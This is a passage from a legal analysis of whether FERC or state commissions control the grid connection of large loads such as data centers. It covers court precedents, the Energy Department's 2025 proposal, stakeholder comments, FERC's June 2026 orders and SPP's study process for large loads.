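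The city utility's connection differs legally from a data center's. The city utility buys power at wholesale and buys transmission in its own name to receive it, so its connection serves two transactions under federal jurisdiction. A data center makes a retail purchase, which section 201(b) leaves to the states, and usually buys no transmission of its own. Anyone who cites the Pacific Gas and Electric orders in a dispute about a data center therefore has to explain why the orders' reasoning about a reseller also applies to a final user. The Energy Department's proposal relied on these precedents to claim federal authority over the connection of large loads.

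### Federal rules with retail consequences

The test for practices that affect federal rates comes from a dispute over demand response, in which grid operators pay customers to use less power when demand is high. An operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it meets demand, and the last offer accepted sets the price for everyone. If a factory will cut its use for less than another power plant would charge to run, the wholesale price falls. In Order No. 745, FERC told operators to pay the same price for a reduction as for generation if the reduction saved wholesale buyers money overall.

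The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down as regulation of the retail market. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to two in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Electric Power Supply Association et al* (2016). Justice Elena Kagan first had to limit the word "affecting", because steel, fuel and labor all influence the price of electricity, and she could not imagine that Congress had meant FERC to regulate those industries. The Court therefore limited FERC to practices that "directly affect" the wholesale rate. Demand response easily met that test, since operators accept these offers only when they lower the wholesale rate. Kagan was discussing wholesale rates, but sections 205 and 206 use the same language for interstate transmission rates.

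The Court then asked whether FERC had regulated retail sales. As an extreme example, Kagan wrote that FERC could not order every consumer to buy a set amount of electricity at retail. The order would certainly change wholesale prices, but it would be unlawful because it would specify the terms of a retail sale. A rule about the wholesale market, however, does not become unlawful because it changes retail prices, even substantially.

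The power producers argued that FERC was in effect raising retail prices. Suppose a factory pays $10 for a unit of electricity but could earn $5 by not using it. The producers said its effective price is $15. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a rate is the amount a customer actually pays, which was still $10 and still a matter for the states. The same reasoning applies beyond demand response. A federal rule does not set a retail rate merely because it makes a data center's retail service less attractive, or more expensive once the utility passes on its costs.

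The case helps FERC less elsewhere for two reasons. First, FERC had let each state forbid its retail customers to take part, and Kagan said this removed any conceivable doubt about the rule. Second, states could not have regulated offers made in a wholesale auction, so a ruling against FERC would have left nobody able to regulate them. The Court read the statute as leaving no such gaps. That argument is weaker when a utility connects its retail customers, because a state commission can already regulate the terms of the connection.

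The D.C. Circuit soon had to decide whether FERC could act without giving states a veto. Order No. 841 required grid operators to open their markets to batteries and other storage, including storage on local distribution networks or behind a customer's meter. FERC refused to let states keep local storage out of those markets. State commissions and local utilities argued that this took away their control over local lines.

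The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2020). FERC decides who may take part in wholesale markets, and a state that barred local storage from them would be interfering with that decision. The order did not regulate the local lines. States could still set safety and reliability requirements, require permits and connection agreements, and make storage owners choose between state and federal markets. The court accepted that such requirements might lawfully hinder FERC's goals.

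The challengers attacked the order on its face, so they had to show that it could never be applied lawfully. The court left states free to sue later if the order was applied to a particular state rule, and expected that some would. Someone defending a state connection rule should therefore be able to show what local purpose it serves. A limit based on what a substation can safely carry is much easier to defend than a rule meant to keep certain customers out of a federal market.

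In a footnote, the D.C. Circuit also explained why the third question has two parts. The exclusion of retail sales is complete, while the exclusions for power plants and local distribution apply "except as specifically provided" elsewhere in the statute. The court noted that it had earlier allowed FERC to regulate generating facilities when addressing a practice that affected wholesale rates. For the storage case, it assumed, without deciding, that FERC may never regulate local distribution facilities. This leaves FERC some room to argue that it can regulate facilities, but not that it can regulate retail sales.

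### State rules that replace a federal rate

The fourth question comes from a case that Maryland lost. The state thought that PJM's capacity auction, which pays power plants to be available in a future year, gave companies too little reason to build plants in Maryland. Verrill's *Hughes v. Talen Energy* describes how the state required its utilities to sign 20-year pricing contracts with a new gas-fired plant. The plant's owner, CPV Maryland, would sell its capacity in the auction. If the auction price fell below the contract price, the utilities would pay CPV the difference, and if it rose above the contract price, CPV would pay them.

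Justice Ginsburg wrote the 2016 opinion for a unanimous Court in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Mktg., LLC*. FERC had approved the auction as the only way to set the price for these sales, but Maryland had guaranteed one seller a different price. According to Justia's *Hughes v. Talen Energy Mktg., LLC* (2016), states may not use regulation that intrudes on FERC's authority, even for legitimate ends. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Invalidates Maryland Power Plant Subsidy Program* notes that the Court relied on both the field that Congress had reserved to FERC and the conflict between the two prices.

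The Supreme Court's ruling against Maryland was narrow. It rejected the state's subsidy because Maryland paid the generator only if its capacity cleared the federal auction, and it left room for measures "untethered to a generator's wholesale market participation". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Rejects Maryland Power Plant Subsidies* (2016) lists alternatives that the Court mentioned but did not rule on, including tax incentives, land grants, direct subsidies and state-owned plants.

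A state that wants more generation for data centers can therefore avoid the defect in Maryland's program by offering a grant toward a plant's construction instead of promising to top up whatever the plant earns in PJM's auction. The decision does not prevent a state commission from setting the retail price that a data center pays.

### What courts owe to FERC's reading of the statute

For forty years, courts deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Lawyers called this Chevron deference, after the 1984 case that established it. The Supreme Court ended the practice on June 28, 2024, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider an agency's view, and give it more weight if the agency has held it consistently and for a long time. But they may not accept it merely because it is reasonable.

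Most of the decisions on FERC's authority survive the end of Chevron deference because they did not depend on it. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court found the Federal Power Act clear on unbundled retail transmission. The Supreme Court said it did not need Chevron in the demand response case, and the D.C. Circuit said the same in the storage case. In Detroit Edison, Judge Sentelle ruled against FERC even though deference still applied.

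The 2007 decision on generators is more open to challenge, because Williams began from the premise that FERC's reading of its own jurisdiction deserved Chevron deference. Under Loper Bright, earlier holdings do not fall merely because they relied on Chevron, so Order No. 2003 should be safe. But if FERC wants to extend the same reasoning to retail customers, it will have to persuade a court that its reading is the best one, whereas until 2024 a plausible reading might have been enough.

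FERC's past inconsistency could also hurt it. In his 2002 dissent, Thomas cited FERC's differing statements about bundled retail transmission as a reason not to defer to the agency. In some, FERC denied having authority over it, and in others it left the matter open. A state could make a similar list today, probably beginning with FERC's statement in Order No. 888 about delivery to final users.

Loper Bright changes much less when FERC is plainly acting within its authority. Congress told FERC to decide what is "just and reasonable", and the U.S. Supreme Court recognized in Loper Bright that words like "reasonable" can leave an agency discretion. In the demand response case, the Court said that courts give FERC great deference on rates and ask only whether it considered the relevant matters and explained its choice. So a challenger will usually do better arguing that FERC lacked authority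 to set a term than that it set the term badly.

A challenger might also invoke the major questions doctrine. Under West Virginia v. EPA (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. Courts are especially suspicious when an agency newly claims such a power under an old statute. A federal claim over the connection of every large retail customer would fit that description fairly well, because the statute dates from 1935, the states have long handled these connections, and the investment at stake is enormous.

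The doctrine looks much weaker against rules on how a utility requests and pays for interstate transmission, because Congress told FERC to regulate that kind of service. The Supreme Court also refused in 2002 to limit FERC's authority to what Congress could have foreseen in 1935. No decision discussed here applies the doctrine to section 201(b), so its effect there is hard to predict. It probably helps a challenge most when the statute's text already gives the challenger a strong argument and a judge doubts that connecting a retail customer is "transmission."

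### A retail customer on a transmission line

The cases settle some questions about the 300 MW project. If the state commission sets a price for each megawatt-hour and requires the developer to sign a ten-year contract with a minimum bill, those are terms of a retail sale. FERC may not change them, even if different terms would be better for the wholesale market. If FERC approves a higher charge for the network service that the utility buys from PJM, that charge is a rate for interstate transmission, and the developer cannot defeat it by showing that the utility will pass the cost on.

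Federal authority over transmission would be even clearer if the state required utilities to sell transmission separately from power and the developer chose to buy it that way. The developer would then be a transmission customer under the federal tariff, as in the part of the 2002 case that New York lost. The state would still regulate the sale of power to the developer and any delivery over local distribution lines.

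Without unbundling, the hardest question is whether connecting the data center to the 230 kV line is part of interstate transmission. FERC's supporters can cite Tennessee Power and the 2007 decision, which together treat interconnection as part of transmission and allow FERC to set its terms. The states can answer that the 2007 decision covered only connections made for wholesale sales, and that connecting an end user is part of selling electricity to that user. None of the court decisions involved a retail customer asking to be connected to a transmission line.

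The status of the short line and substation that serve only the data center is also uncertain. They are close to a retail customer, they probably branch off without forming a loop, and power flows in but not out, so most of the seven factors favor classifying them as local distribution. Their voltage suggests transmission, at least as far as the customer's own transformers. If the developer owns the short line, it could also argue that the line falls outside FERC's jurisdiction because section 201(b) excludes lines that carry only power "consumed wholly by the transmitter". Either argument would apply only to the equipment that serves the site, and the utility's main 230 kV line would still be part of the interstate network.

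FERC might be able to leave the connection itself to the state and still regulate the utility's request for transmission and the study that follows. It could regulate them either as part of transmission service, which is the focus of its June order to PJM, or as practices that directly affect transmission rates. But the utility requests this transmission to make a bundled retail sale, and the Supreme Court has never decided how far FERC may regulate the transmission inside such a sale.

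## Who controls the physical connection, and the objections to a federal claim

FERC has never decided whether it or the states control the physical connection between a large retail customer and the transmission system. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to claim that authority, and every state commission that commented raised concerns. In June 2026, FERC neither accepted nor rejected the claim. States still regulate these connections, but no ruling requires FERC to leave the matter to them.

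### The Energy Department's legal argument

Wright made his case in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025), a letter with the proposal attached. He conceded that FERC "has not exerted jurisdiction over load interconnections" in the past. In his view, though, connecting a large load directly to the transmission system fell squarely within FERC's authority, and he offered four legal justifications:

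- **Connection is part of transmission.** In Order No. 2003, FERC called the connection of generators a "critical component of open access transmission service". Open access means that a utility must offer others transmission on terms comparable to its own. Wright argued that the same reasoning covers large loads, so FERC may set minimum terms for connecting them.
- **Connection affects wholesale rates.** Wright called the connection of large loads a practice that directly affects wholesale rates, citing the Supreme Court's 2016 decision on demand response.
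- **Retail sales stay with the states.** Even if the large load is an end user, FERC would regulate only its connection and not the sale of power to it. States would also keep their authority over siting and expanding power plants.
- **The statute's purpose supports federal authority.** Congress gave FERC exclusive authority over interstate transmission, and Wright wrote that any large load connecting to the transmission system does so to obtain transmission service and its benefits.

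The claim depends mostly on the comparison with generators. The point about retail sales answers an objection but does not give FERC any power, and the argument from purpose assumes that connecting a load is part of transmitting power to it. Wright also quoted at length from Justice Thomas's 2002 dissent, which went further than the majority by suggesting that FERC might have to regulate every utility with transmission lines to end discrimination.

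Wright proposed limiting federal authority to connections made directly to transmission facilities, as identified by FERC's seven-factor test for local distribution. A data center connected to a local distribution line would stay under state rules whatever its size. Wright took his 20 MW threshold for direct connections from FERC's rule for generators, and asked whether another threshold would be better or whether FERC needed one at all.

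Several of the proposal's fourteen principles would have changed how a developer connects a large load to the grid. Large loads would have faced standardized study deposits, readiness requirements and penalties for withdrawing. Grid engineers would have studied large loads together with new generators where practical. A developer could also have chosen to build some of the connection equipment itself, as generators can.

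When a load and a generator share a connection, the study would have covered only the rights they asked for. In Wright's example, a 500 MW load beside a 600 MW power plant might ask to send 100 MW to the grid and take nothing from it. Other principles addressed upgrade costs and loads that agree to curtailment.

Under this plan, the developer of the hypothetical 300 MW project would probably have applied to connect under a federal tariff and signed a standard federal agreement. It would still have bought its power from the local utility at a price the state commission oversees.

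### Who opposed the claim and who supported it

The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents state commissions, led the opposition. Its board adopted a resolution in November 2025 asking FERC to preserve state authority over retail service. NARUC went further in its *Initial Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* (2025), arguing that the Federal Power Act puts load connections of any size outside FERC's jurisdiction.

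Nineteen state commissions filed their own comments. All warned that federal authority over load connections would or could intrude on state control of retail rates and service, according to NARUC's *Reply Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners*. They included California, New York, Georgia and North Dakota, so the objection did not follow party lines. It also came both from states that let customers choose a supplier, such as Pennsylvania and Ohio, and from states that rely on utilities to generate, deliver and sell the power, such as Georgia and North Carolina.

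The Organization of PJM States (OPSI), a group of state regulators, opposed a unilateral federal claim, with Ohio abstaining. The Organization of MISO States, another such group, asked for two more weeks to comment, saying the questions were technically and legally complex (FERC, *Notice Granting Extension of Time*, 2025). FERC gave everyone one more week.

The main support came from companies that want to connect to the grid or sell power to those that do. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told FERC that a patchwork of rules was creating uncertainty and delaying investment, Utility Dive reported. The coalition wanted a more uniform process at the transmission level, with protection for existing agreements and no repeat studies for advanced projects. The solar industry's trade association, SEIA (2025), also asked for clear rules. The Institute for Progress, a research group, strongly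 supported the proposal's principles.

NRG, a power company, backed the proposal's goals but asked FERC to drop the 20 MW minimum and to auction connection capacity, according to New Project Media's *State regulators fire initial salvos against FERC rulemaking over large-load interconnection*. NRG also wanted loads already waiting in state queues to be able to stay under state rules.

Not all companies fully supported a federal claim. Meta recommended that FERC begin with guidance and best practices and set minimum standards only where appropriate, because a detailed national rule could slow utilities that already connect data centers efficiently. Talen, which owns power plants, predicted litigation between FERC and the states that would delay new generation. NARUC chose these passages to support its own case, so they do not show what most companies thought, only that a company could want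 faster connections and still doubt that a federal claim would bring them.

### Whether a connection is part of a retail sale

Wright and the states disagreed most directly about what a data center is seeking when it asks to connect. Wright said it is seeking transmission service. OPSI's *Initial Comments of the Organization of PJM States, Inc* (2025) replied that the utility may be seeking transmission, but the end user wants a connection to buy power at retail. On this view, FERC cannot take over the connection without taking over part of retail service.

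Wright's own principles give the states some support, because they make "utilities serving large loads" responsible for transmission service and for the ancillary services that keep the grid stable. The data center would have connected under federal rules while its utility bought the transmission service, which is roughly how most data centers buy power today. That fits poorly with the claim that the data center connects to obtain transmission service for itself.

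The states' argument also has a gap. NARUC wrote that the statute reserves retail rates and services, including retail connections, to the states. But section 201(b) refers to a "sale", not to retail service as a whole, so NARUC has to show that a connection is part of either the sale or local distribution, which the statute excludes separately. NARUC also relied on section 201(a), which is only a statement of policy.

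Some connection terms are easier to separate from a sale of power than others. FERC could require a data center to install equipment that keeps a fault on its site from spreading to the grid, and that rule would not set a price for power or decide who sells it. A deadline for utilities to connect every qualifying customer is harder to separate, because a utility that has to connect a 300 MW customer by next June also has to be ready to supply it by then, and state law normally governs the obligation to supply.

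NARUC also objected that federal rules for one small class of retail customers would upset the balance state commissions strike when they set rates that divide a utility's costs among households, businesses and industry. This is a serious practical concern but a weaker legal argument, because under the 2016 decision a federal rule may change retail rates substantially as long as it does not set them.

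Public power utilities worried that FERC would claim authority over the transmission inside a bundled retail sale. The Large Public Power Council warned that this would put FERC in charge of part of every retail rate, and APPA, the public power association, asked FERC to keep disclaiming that authority. FERC could avoid this problem by regulating connections without regulating the delivery of power. It did something similar for generators, whose interconnection service gives them no right to have their power delivered. A data center with that kind of connection would still need a utility or another lawful supplier to provide its power.

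### The last stretch of line

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2025) argued that the "last mile" to a retail customer always includes some local distribution, even when the customer connects to a high-voltage line and the distribution equipment is hard to identify. It relied on FERC's statement in Order No. 888 that states have authority over delivery to end users. It also cited a 2006 FERC order on PJM, under which a facility that carries no wholesale transaction has no use that FERC regulates.

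The main limit in Wright's proposal was that FERC would regulate only direct connections to transmission facilities. If Pennsylvania is right, that limit would exclude every retail customer, because each would connect through a short piece of state-regulated distribution. Pennsylvania admitted that one of the seven factors, reduced voltage, does not fit very large data centers, but it thought the other six did.

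For the 300 MW project, Pennsylvania's argument is strongest for the dedicated line and substation. The utility's main 230 kV line also carries wholesale power, so the 2006 order would not prevent FERC from claiming jurisdiction over it. The state would therefore have a better case in a dispute over who owns or maintains the dedicated line than in one over new circuit breakers on the main line.

FERC could respond by citing the 2007 ruling that an interconnection is not itself a facility, but it would still have to show that a data center's connection involves a transaction under federal jurisdiction.

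Other commenters doubted that anyone could apply the proposed limit consistently. PJM (2025) asked whether the seven-factor test would work case by case, and whether developers might design their connections to avoid federal authority. NRG suggested presuming that FERC has authority at 230 kV unless someone shows otherwise. That would make most cases easier, but it would give voltage far more weight than it has among the seven factors.

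Wright's proposal added to the uncertainty by using "transmission system" interchangeably with "bulk power system", a term from federal reliability law. In its *Comments of the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association* (2025), NRECA urged FERC to define the transmission system by the seven-factor test alone. The North Carolina commission objected even to that, because it feared that classifying facilities under the test would put parts of retail connections under federal control.

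Pennsylvania saw more room for federal rules where a load and a generator share one connection. Power can flow both ways through that connection, and FERC already regulates how generators connect to transmission. The state said it might welcome federal guidance on studying such pairs together, if this shortened the studies and reduced the need for new lines.

### The effect on wholesale prices

Connecting a large data center can raise wholesale prices for everyone in the region, and Wright argued that this gave FERC authority over the connection. NRECA said it was not clear how the proposal depended on this argument. Pennsylvania replied by quoting FERC's October 2025 order rejecting Tri-State's filing, in which FERC said that it may not regulate retail rates "no matter how direct, or dramatic" the impact on wholesale rates.

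Pennsylvania extended this to facilities that deliver power only to end users. That extension is disputable because the exclusion for facilities is less absolute than the one for retail sales. Even so, the effect on wholesale prices looks like the weakest of Wright's justifications. When a state approves a data center's retail contract, that can raise wholesale prices just as much as connecting the data center does, and FERC plainly cannot regulate the contract. The effect on prices therefore doesn't help decide whether a connection is part of transmission or part of the retail sale.

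### FERC's past practice and the evidence of discrimination

NASUCA (2025), which represents state consumer advocates, stressed that Wright was asking FERC to regulate retail connections, "an area that FERC has never regulated". NARUC also emphasized this history and took FERC's silence as recognition that the matter belongs to the states.

An agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused. FERC, for example, had no standard rules for connecting generators until 2003. But courts give more weight to a long-held reading of the statute, and FERC did not have one here. Pennsylvania also invoked the major questions doctrine against the proposal.

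OPSI argued more persuasively from the history that utilities have no incentive to discriminate against data centers. FERC wrote Order No. 888, and in part its 2003 rule for generators, to stop utilities from favoring their own power plants. A data center doesn't compete with the utility the way a rival generator does, and it brings new retail sales and a reason to invest in new equipment. OPSI also pointed out that Wright had offered no evidence that existing connection processes were discriminatory.

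This is a strong objection to copying the generator rules, though OPSI overstated it. Where state law allows a choice, a utility may well prefer a data center that buys power from it to one that wants to buy elsewhere. The Data Center Coalition asked for rules that would support data centers buying from the wholesale market and other sources, and those data centers are the most likely to meet resistance. FERC would need evidence that utilities resist them.

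FERC could also find that an unclear or needlessly slow process is unjust and unreasonable, which wouldn't require it to show that favoritism occurred. It would still have to establish its authority over the connection first.

### Whether state processes already work

State regulators said they were already dealing with large loads. NARUC counted at least 20 states with large-load tariffs or similar measures approved or pending. Georgia expected nearly 10 GW of new large-load demand and had changed its rules so that customers above 100 MW cover their cost of service. It told FERC that its own system could approve connections more efficiently than a federal one, New Project Media reported. Arkansas pointed to new state laws and to recent reforms at SPP and MISO that speed up reviews. North Carolina had begun requiring twice-yearly reports on large loads.

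Pennsylvania was less far along. On November 6, 2025, two weeks before comments were due, its commission issued a tentative model tariff for customers of at least 50 MW, or 100 MW across several sites. The commission had found general agreement that large customers needed guidance on connection costs, studies, contract length, exit fees and collateral.

These examples show that states were active, but they provide little evidence of how quickly anyone gets connected. NARUC described the state tariffs mainly as financial commitments, minimum contract terms and curtailment rules. A tariff can protect other customers well and still leave a developer waiting a year for a study.

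Virginia is a more relevant example. Its commission directed Dominion, the main utility in the country's largest cluster of data centers, to file its procedures for queueing large loads, and Dominion did so in February 2026, according to NARUC. A state can evidently review the queue itself, though Virginia did so only after Wright had made his proposal.

A federal process might not have been faster, at least at first. PJM said it would set up a federal queue if FERC ordered one, but expected this to take at least 12 months after FERC approved the details. It also warned that the new process could slow the existing queue for generators, which the region needs to supply the data centers. MISO told FERC that standard procedures could undo work already under way in its states, and suggested a policy statement instead of a rule.

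The proposed 20 MW threshold made the rule look more disruptive than it needed to be. OPSI said that states in the PJM region had approved or were considering thresholds of 25 to 100 MW. The US Chamber of Commerce suggested 75 to 100 MW, and only in regions where existing processes were failing. At 20 MW, the rule would also have covered ordinary factories. In June FERC suggested 50 MW to PJM, which addresses much of this criticism but not the legal objections.

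How well a state connects retail customers does not determine whether the state or FERC has authority over those connections. If the authority is the state's, FERC cannot use poor performance as a reason to take over. If FERC has the authority, evidence that a state does the job well could still persuade it to leave that state's rules alone.

Some of FERC's critics worried less about federal rules themselves than about weak ones. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) said that if FERC claimed authority but declined to require strong protections, such as large security deposits, it should not stop states from imposing their own.

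### Franchises, competition and siting

NASUCA feared that data centers would use a federal connection to bypass utilities with exclusive retail territories and buy directly from the wholesale market. Wright had said he was leaving retail sales alone. But the Data Center Coalition asked for rules that support purchases from the wholesale market, which suggests that some customers hoped for more than a new procedure for connecting to the grid.

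Two provisions of the Federal Power Act limit what FERC can order. Section 212(g) bars any order "inconsistent with any State law which governs the retail marketing areas" of utilities. Section 212(h) bars FERC from ordering transmission "directly to an ultimate consumer", known as retail wheeling. FERC acknowledged this second limit in Order No. 888.

NRECA, which represents electric cooperatives, took a more moderate position than NARUC. It did not rule out FERC regulation of large-load connections, but said that FERC would have to respect these two sections and the exclusion of retail sales, and that a federal connection process could not be a "backdoor route to retail competition".

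The effect of these limits depends on how much a federal connection rule gives the customer. Suppose the utility has agreed to supply the 300 MW project, and FERC requires it to answer the connection request by a fixed date. Neither section seems to bar that requirement, because the project keeps the same supplier and nobody has to carry another seller's power to it. If the utility instead refuses service, and the developer asks FERC to order a connection so that it can buy from an independent power plant, both sections would very likely bar that order in a state with exclusive territories.

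Siting raises a similar problem. Wright disclaimed authority over siting power plants, but his proposal would have let some developers build their own connection equipment. OPSI insisted that any such option recognize state siting and permitting authority as absolute. Otherwise, a developer might have a federal right to build a substation or short line that the state had not approved. FERC could avoid this conflict by making the option subject to state permits.

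### What the June orders left undecided

The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, had told FERC that it could make meaningful reforms "without wading into the most sensitive jurisdictional issues". FERC largely took this approach in June. In its PJM order, it claimed authority over how PJM and its transmission owners study requests for transmission service on behalf of large loads, but said in paragraph 49 that it "need not comprehensively address" its jurisdiction over other aspects of adding these loads "at this time".

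The physical connection of a retail customer is the most important of those other aspects. FERC noted that it had regulated "certain interconnections" as part of transmission service, but did not say whether it might also regulate those of retail customers. It also did not include them in its list of what states will continue to regulate.

For now, this leaves state authority unchanged. A state commission can still review a utility's application forms, queue rules and connection agreements, and decide disputes about them. If the utility and the developer of the 300 MW project disagree about who should build the dedicated substation, the developer should start with the state commission. If they disagree about the utility's request for transmission or the study of that request, the developer should look to the federal tariff, though a single delay can involve both kinds of dispute.

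A state should not cite paragraph 49 as a ruling in its favor. FERC describes its authority over the terms of interstate transmission as exclusive. A developer could therefore challenge a state connection rule in court, arguing that connection is part of transmission and that federal law already displaces the rule. The state could answer that the Supreme Court let FERC leave bundled retail transmission to the states, and that FERC has never regulated these connections. The state's argument seems stronger as long as FERC does not regulate them, but no court has decided the question.

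FERC did not indicate what it would do next. It could return to Wright's proposal and draft a national rule on connections, or take up the question in a single case, perhaps after a grid operator proposes connection terms in its own tariff. It would be easiest to start with a load that shares a connection with a generator, where even Pennsylvania saw room for federal rules, or with a retail customer that buys unbundled transmission in its own name.

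FERC would find it much harder to defend a claim over ordinary bundled customers. It would have to explain why a connection it had always left to the states is part of interstate transmission, though it would not have to reverse anything it decided in June.

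## FERC's claim over the request for service and the engineering study

In its June order to PJM, FERC made a narrower claim than Energy Secretary Chris Wright had proposed. It asserted exclusive authority over how a grid operator and its transmission owners study a request for transmission service to a large load, including how they decide whether the grid needs new equipment. A large data center normally needs such a study before it can draw power, so FERC would have a role even where the state regulates the connection.

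FERC found that it has authority over the request for service and the engineering study, but its findings of fault in PJM's tariff were preliminary. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) also describes the orders as finding exclusive federal jurisdiction. The law firm Van Ness Feldman calls the orders one of FERC's "most explicit statements to date" on the subject.

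### How FERC gets from transmission to the study

FERC's argument has four steps:

1. FERC has exclusive authority over the terms of interstate transmission service and over practices that directly affect its rates. A utility that supplies a data center in PJM buys this service.
2. Before the utility can get the service, engineers must study whether the grid can provide it and which network upgrades it would need.
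3. The cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates.
4. The study therefore directly affects transmission rates, and FERC must ensure that it is just and reasonable.

FERC also called the study "an essential component" of providing transmission service. If a court agrees, FERC may regulate the study as part of the service, without having to prove any effect on rates. To argue that the study does affect rates, FERC cited Order No. 1000, its 2011 rule on regional transmission planning. In that rule, FERC reasoned that planners decide which lines a region needs, and that those choices directly affect what customers pay.

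This argument is stronger than Wright's claim about wholesale prices, which a state-approved retail contract can affect just as much. The study determines what equipment the transmission system needs to meet new demand. A retail contract can also lead to upgrades, so the same objection could apply here, but the contract only creates the demand. That seems a sound reason to treat the study and the contract differently.

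The harder objection is that the hypothetical 300 MW project buys bundled retail service, and the Supreme Court has never decided how far FERC may regulate the transmission included in that service. FERC responds by focusing on the utility, which is the Eligible Customer and already buys network service under PJM's federal tariff. A utility outside the grid operators that uses its own lines to serve its own retail customers would have a stronger objection.

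FERC defined requests for service broadly. They include a formal application for new service, a new or modified delivery point (a place where power leaves the transmission system for the utility's customers), large loads that a network customer includes in its reported growth, and requests from end users that buy unbundled transmission. The 300 MW project therefore falls within FERC's claim even though its utility would only notify PJM of the new load and amend an existing agreement.

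In PJM, transmission owners study most new retail load in their own local planning. FERC said it did not want to change that division of work but wanted clear study rules in the federal tariff. A federal deadline could therefore apply to engineers at a utility whose retail business the state regulates.

The study could also cover some of the equipment used for the physical connection. FERC wants the final report to identify both network upgrades and "Direct Assignment Facilities", which serve a single transmission customer and might include the project's dedicated line or substation. FERC can require the utility to identify that equipment without deciding who regulates its construction or the connection agreement, but the developer's report would then cover matters regulated by both FERC and the state.

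### What FERC left to the states

In paragraph 48, FERC said that states will continue to regulate the specific terms of retail sales to large loads, who may sell at retail, and the siting and construction of the large-load project. A federal study therefore does not give a developer the right to build on a particular piece of land.

The list is not complete. In the same paragraph, FERC acknowledged that the Federal Power Act reserves authority over power plants and local distribution facilities to the states. Later in the order, it said that states decide how utilities recover transmission costs from their retail customers.

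FERC did not say whether "specific terms of retail sales" includes rules on how quickly a data center may increase its demand or when its power may be cut off. A retail contract can contain both kinds of rules, and FERC was considering both for PJM's federal tariff.

### SPP's study process

FERC's main model was the process SPP had designed for itself. SPP filed it on October 24, 2025, the day after Wright sent his proposal to FERC, and FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026) approved it on January 14. Requests to connect loads above 100 MW in SPP had peaked at nearly 11 GW in 2022 and fallen to about 6 GW in 2024. SPP thought its inability to study requests quickly enough might have partly caused the drop.

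SPP set its main threshold at 50 MW after consulting a survey by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. SPP added a 10 MW threshold for connections at or below 69 kV because such lines are common in its region and smaller loads can strain them. Batteries do not count as large loads, and neither do existing customers unless they expand.

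A utility starts the process by asking SPP for a new or modified delivery point. SPP already had one study for utilities with enough generation to serve their forecast load and another for utilities without it. A large load now needs up to three more:

- **The main study.** SPP calculates how power would flow through the network and how much current a short circuit would produce. The utility has 30 days to return the study agreement with a $10,000 nonrefundable fee and a $100,000 deposit, or SPP treats the request as withdrawn.
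- **An electromagnetic transient study.** If the main study finds weaknesses caused by the new load, SPP also models very fast changes in voltage and current. This requires another $200,000 deposit.
- **The transmission owner's own study.** The owner of the local lines may require further analysis and a $25,000 deposit, or decide that its existing study is enough.

The utility pays the actual cost of the studies and gets back any excess deposit. For the 300 MW project, the fee and all three deposits would total at most $335,000. FERC found that the deposits would help discourage speculative requests, but a developer planning a data center of that size could easily afford several such requests.

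SPP has 90 days to finish the main study, beginning only once it has the signed agreement, the data and the deposit. If SPP cannot finish in time, it must tell the utility and estimate how much longer it needs. A developer should therefore treat 90 days as a target and make sure its utility has complete data before the 90 days begin.

Once the data center starts operating, it must have hourly demand forecasts, send real-time data and give the transmission operator a way to disconnect it remotely. Its demand may not rise or fall by more than 20 MW a minute unless SPP directs otherwise, so the 300 MW project would need at least 15 minutes to go from zero to full load. At the utility's expense, the transmission owner also installs a device that takes very frequent, precisely timed measurements.

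Large loads must also meet SPP's ride-through requirements, which cover how equipment behaves when the grid's voltage or frequency briefly leaves its normal range. Without these rules, a data center might switch to backup power during a short voltage dip. If several did so at once, the grid would suddenly lose hundreds of megawatts of demand and could become unstable.

SPP's market monitor supported the filing but questioned the exemption for existing loads. It wanted those loads to meet the requirements immediately or in the near future. An older data center can cause the same electrical problems as a new one.

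SPP's transmission owners argued that the process did not intrude on state regulation because it did not set retail terms and largely followed existing procedures, with stricter requirements. The Louisiana, Missouri and Texas commissions joined the case, but FERC's summary of the comments includes no objection from them. FERC's findings on the study process concerned reliability and cost, not the division between federal and state authority. The approval is therefore good evidence that FERC considers these terms reasonable, but weak precedent on whether a state could successfully challenge them.

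According to SPP, former FERC commissioner Allison Clements has urged the whole industry to adopt SPP's approach. Her endorsement is a judgment of the design and doesn't show how often SPP meets its 90-day target.

### What PJM's tariff may have to contain

Most of the features FERC asked PJM to add, or justify leaving out, resemble SPP's. PJM would accept applications on a rolling basis, charge a nonrefundable fee and require more proof of readiness at each stage of the study. FERC suggested "meaningful milestones and/or financial commitments" as proof. Rising requirements should deter speculation better than a single deposit because developers would have to commit more as their projects advanced.

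The utility would also have to tell PJM about substantially similar requests for the same large customer. If several utilities count the same project, engineers waste time on studies and forecasters overestimate demand. The Texas grid operator has proposed a similar disclosure rule.

FERC thought 60 to 90 days was a reasonable limit for the study. The report would list the equipment needed, with a nonbinding estimate of its cost and construction time. Engineers would have to consider the load's unusual electrical behavior and any willingness by the customer to use less power when the grid is under strain, since using less power then might make some upgrades unnecessary.

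PJM and its transmission owners would also have to consider ways to carry more power on existing lines in every study, even if the utility did not ask. For example, they might replace a line's conductors with ones that carry more current, or adjust the line's limit to the weather. Industry groups told FERC that such measures often take one to three years. FERC would not require PJM to use them, but if engineers chose a conventional upgrade, the report would have to explain why the alternatives were not feasible or would not be cheaper or faster.

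The operating rules under consideration resemble SPP's and cover forecasts, real-time data, communications, ramp rates, ride-through and remote disconnection. FERC wanted PJM to put the rules in its standard service agreements because they might not be enforceable otherwise.

### Services for loads willing to limit their use

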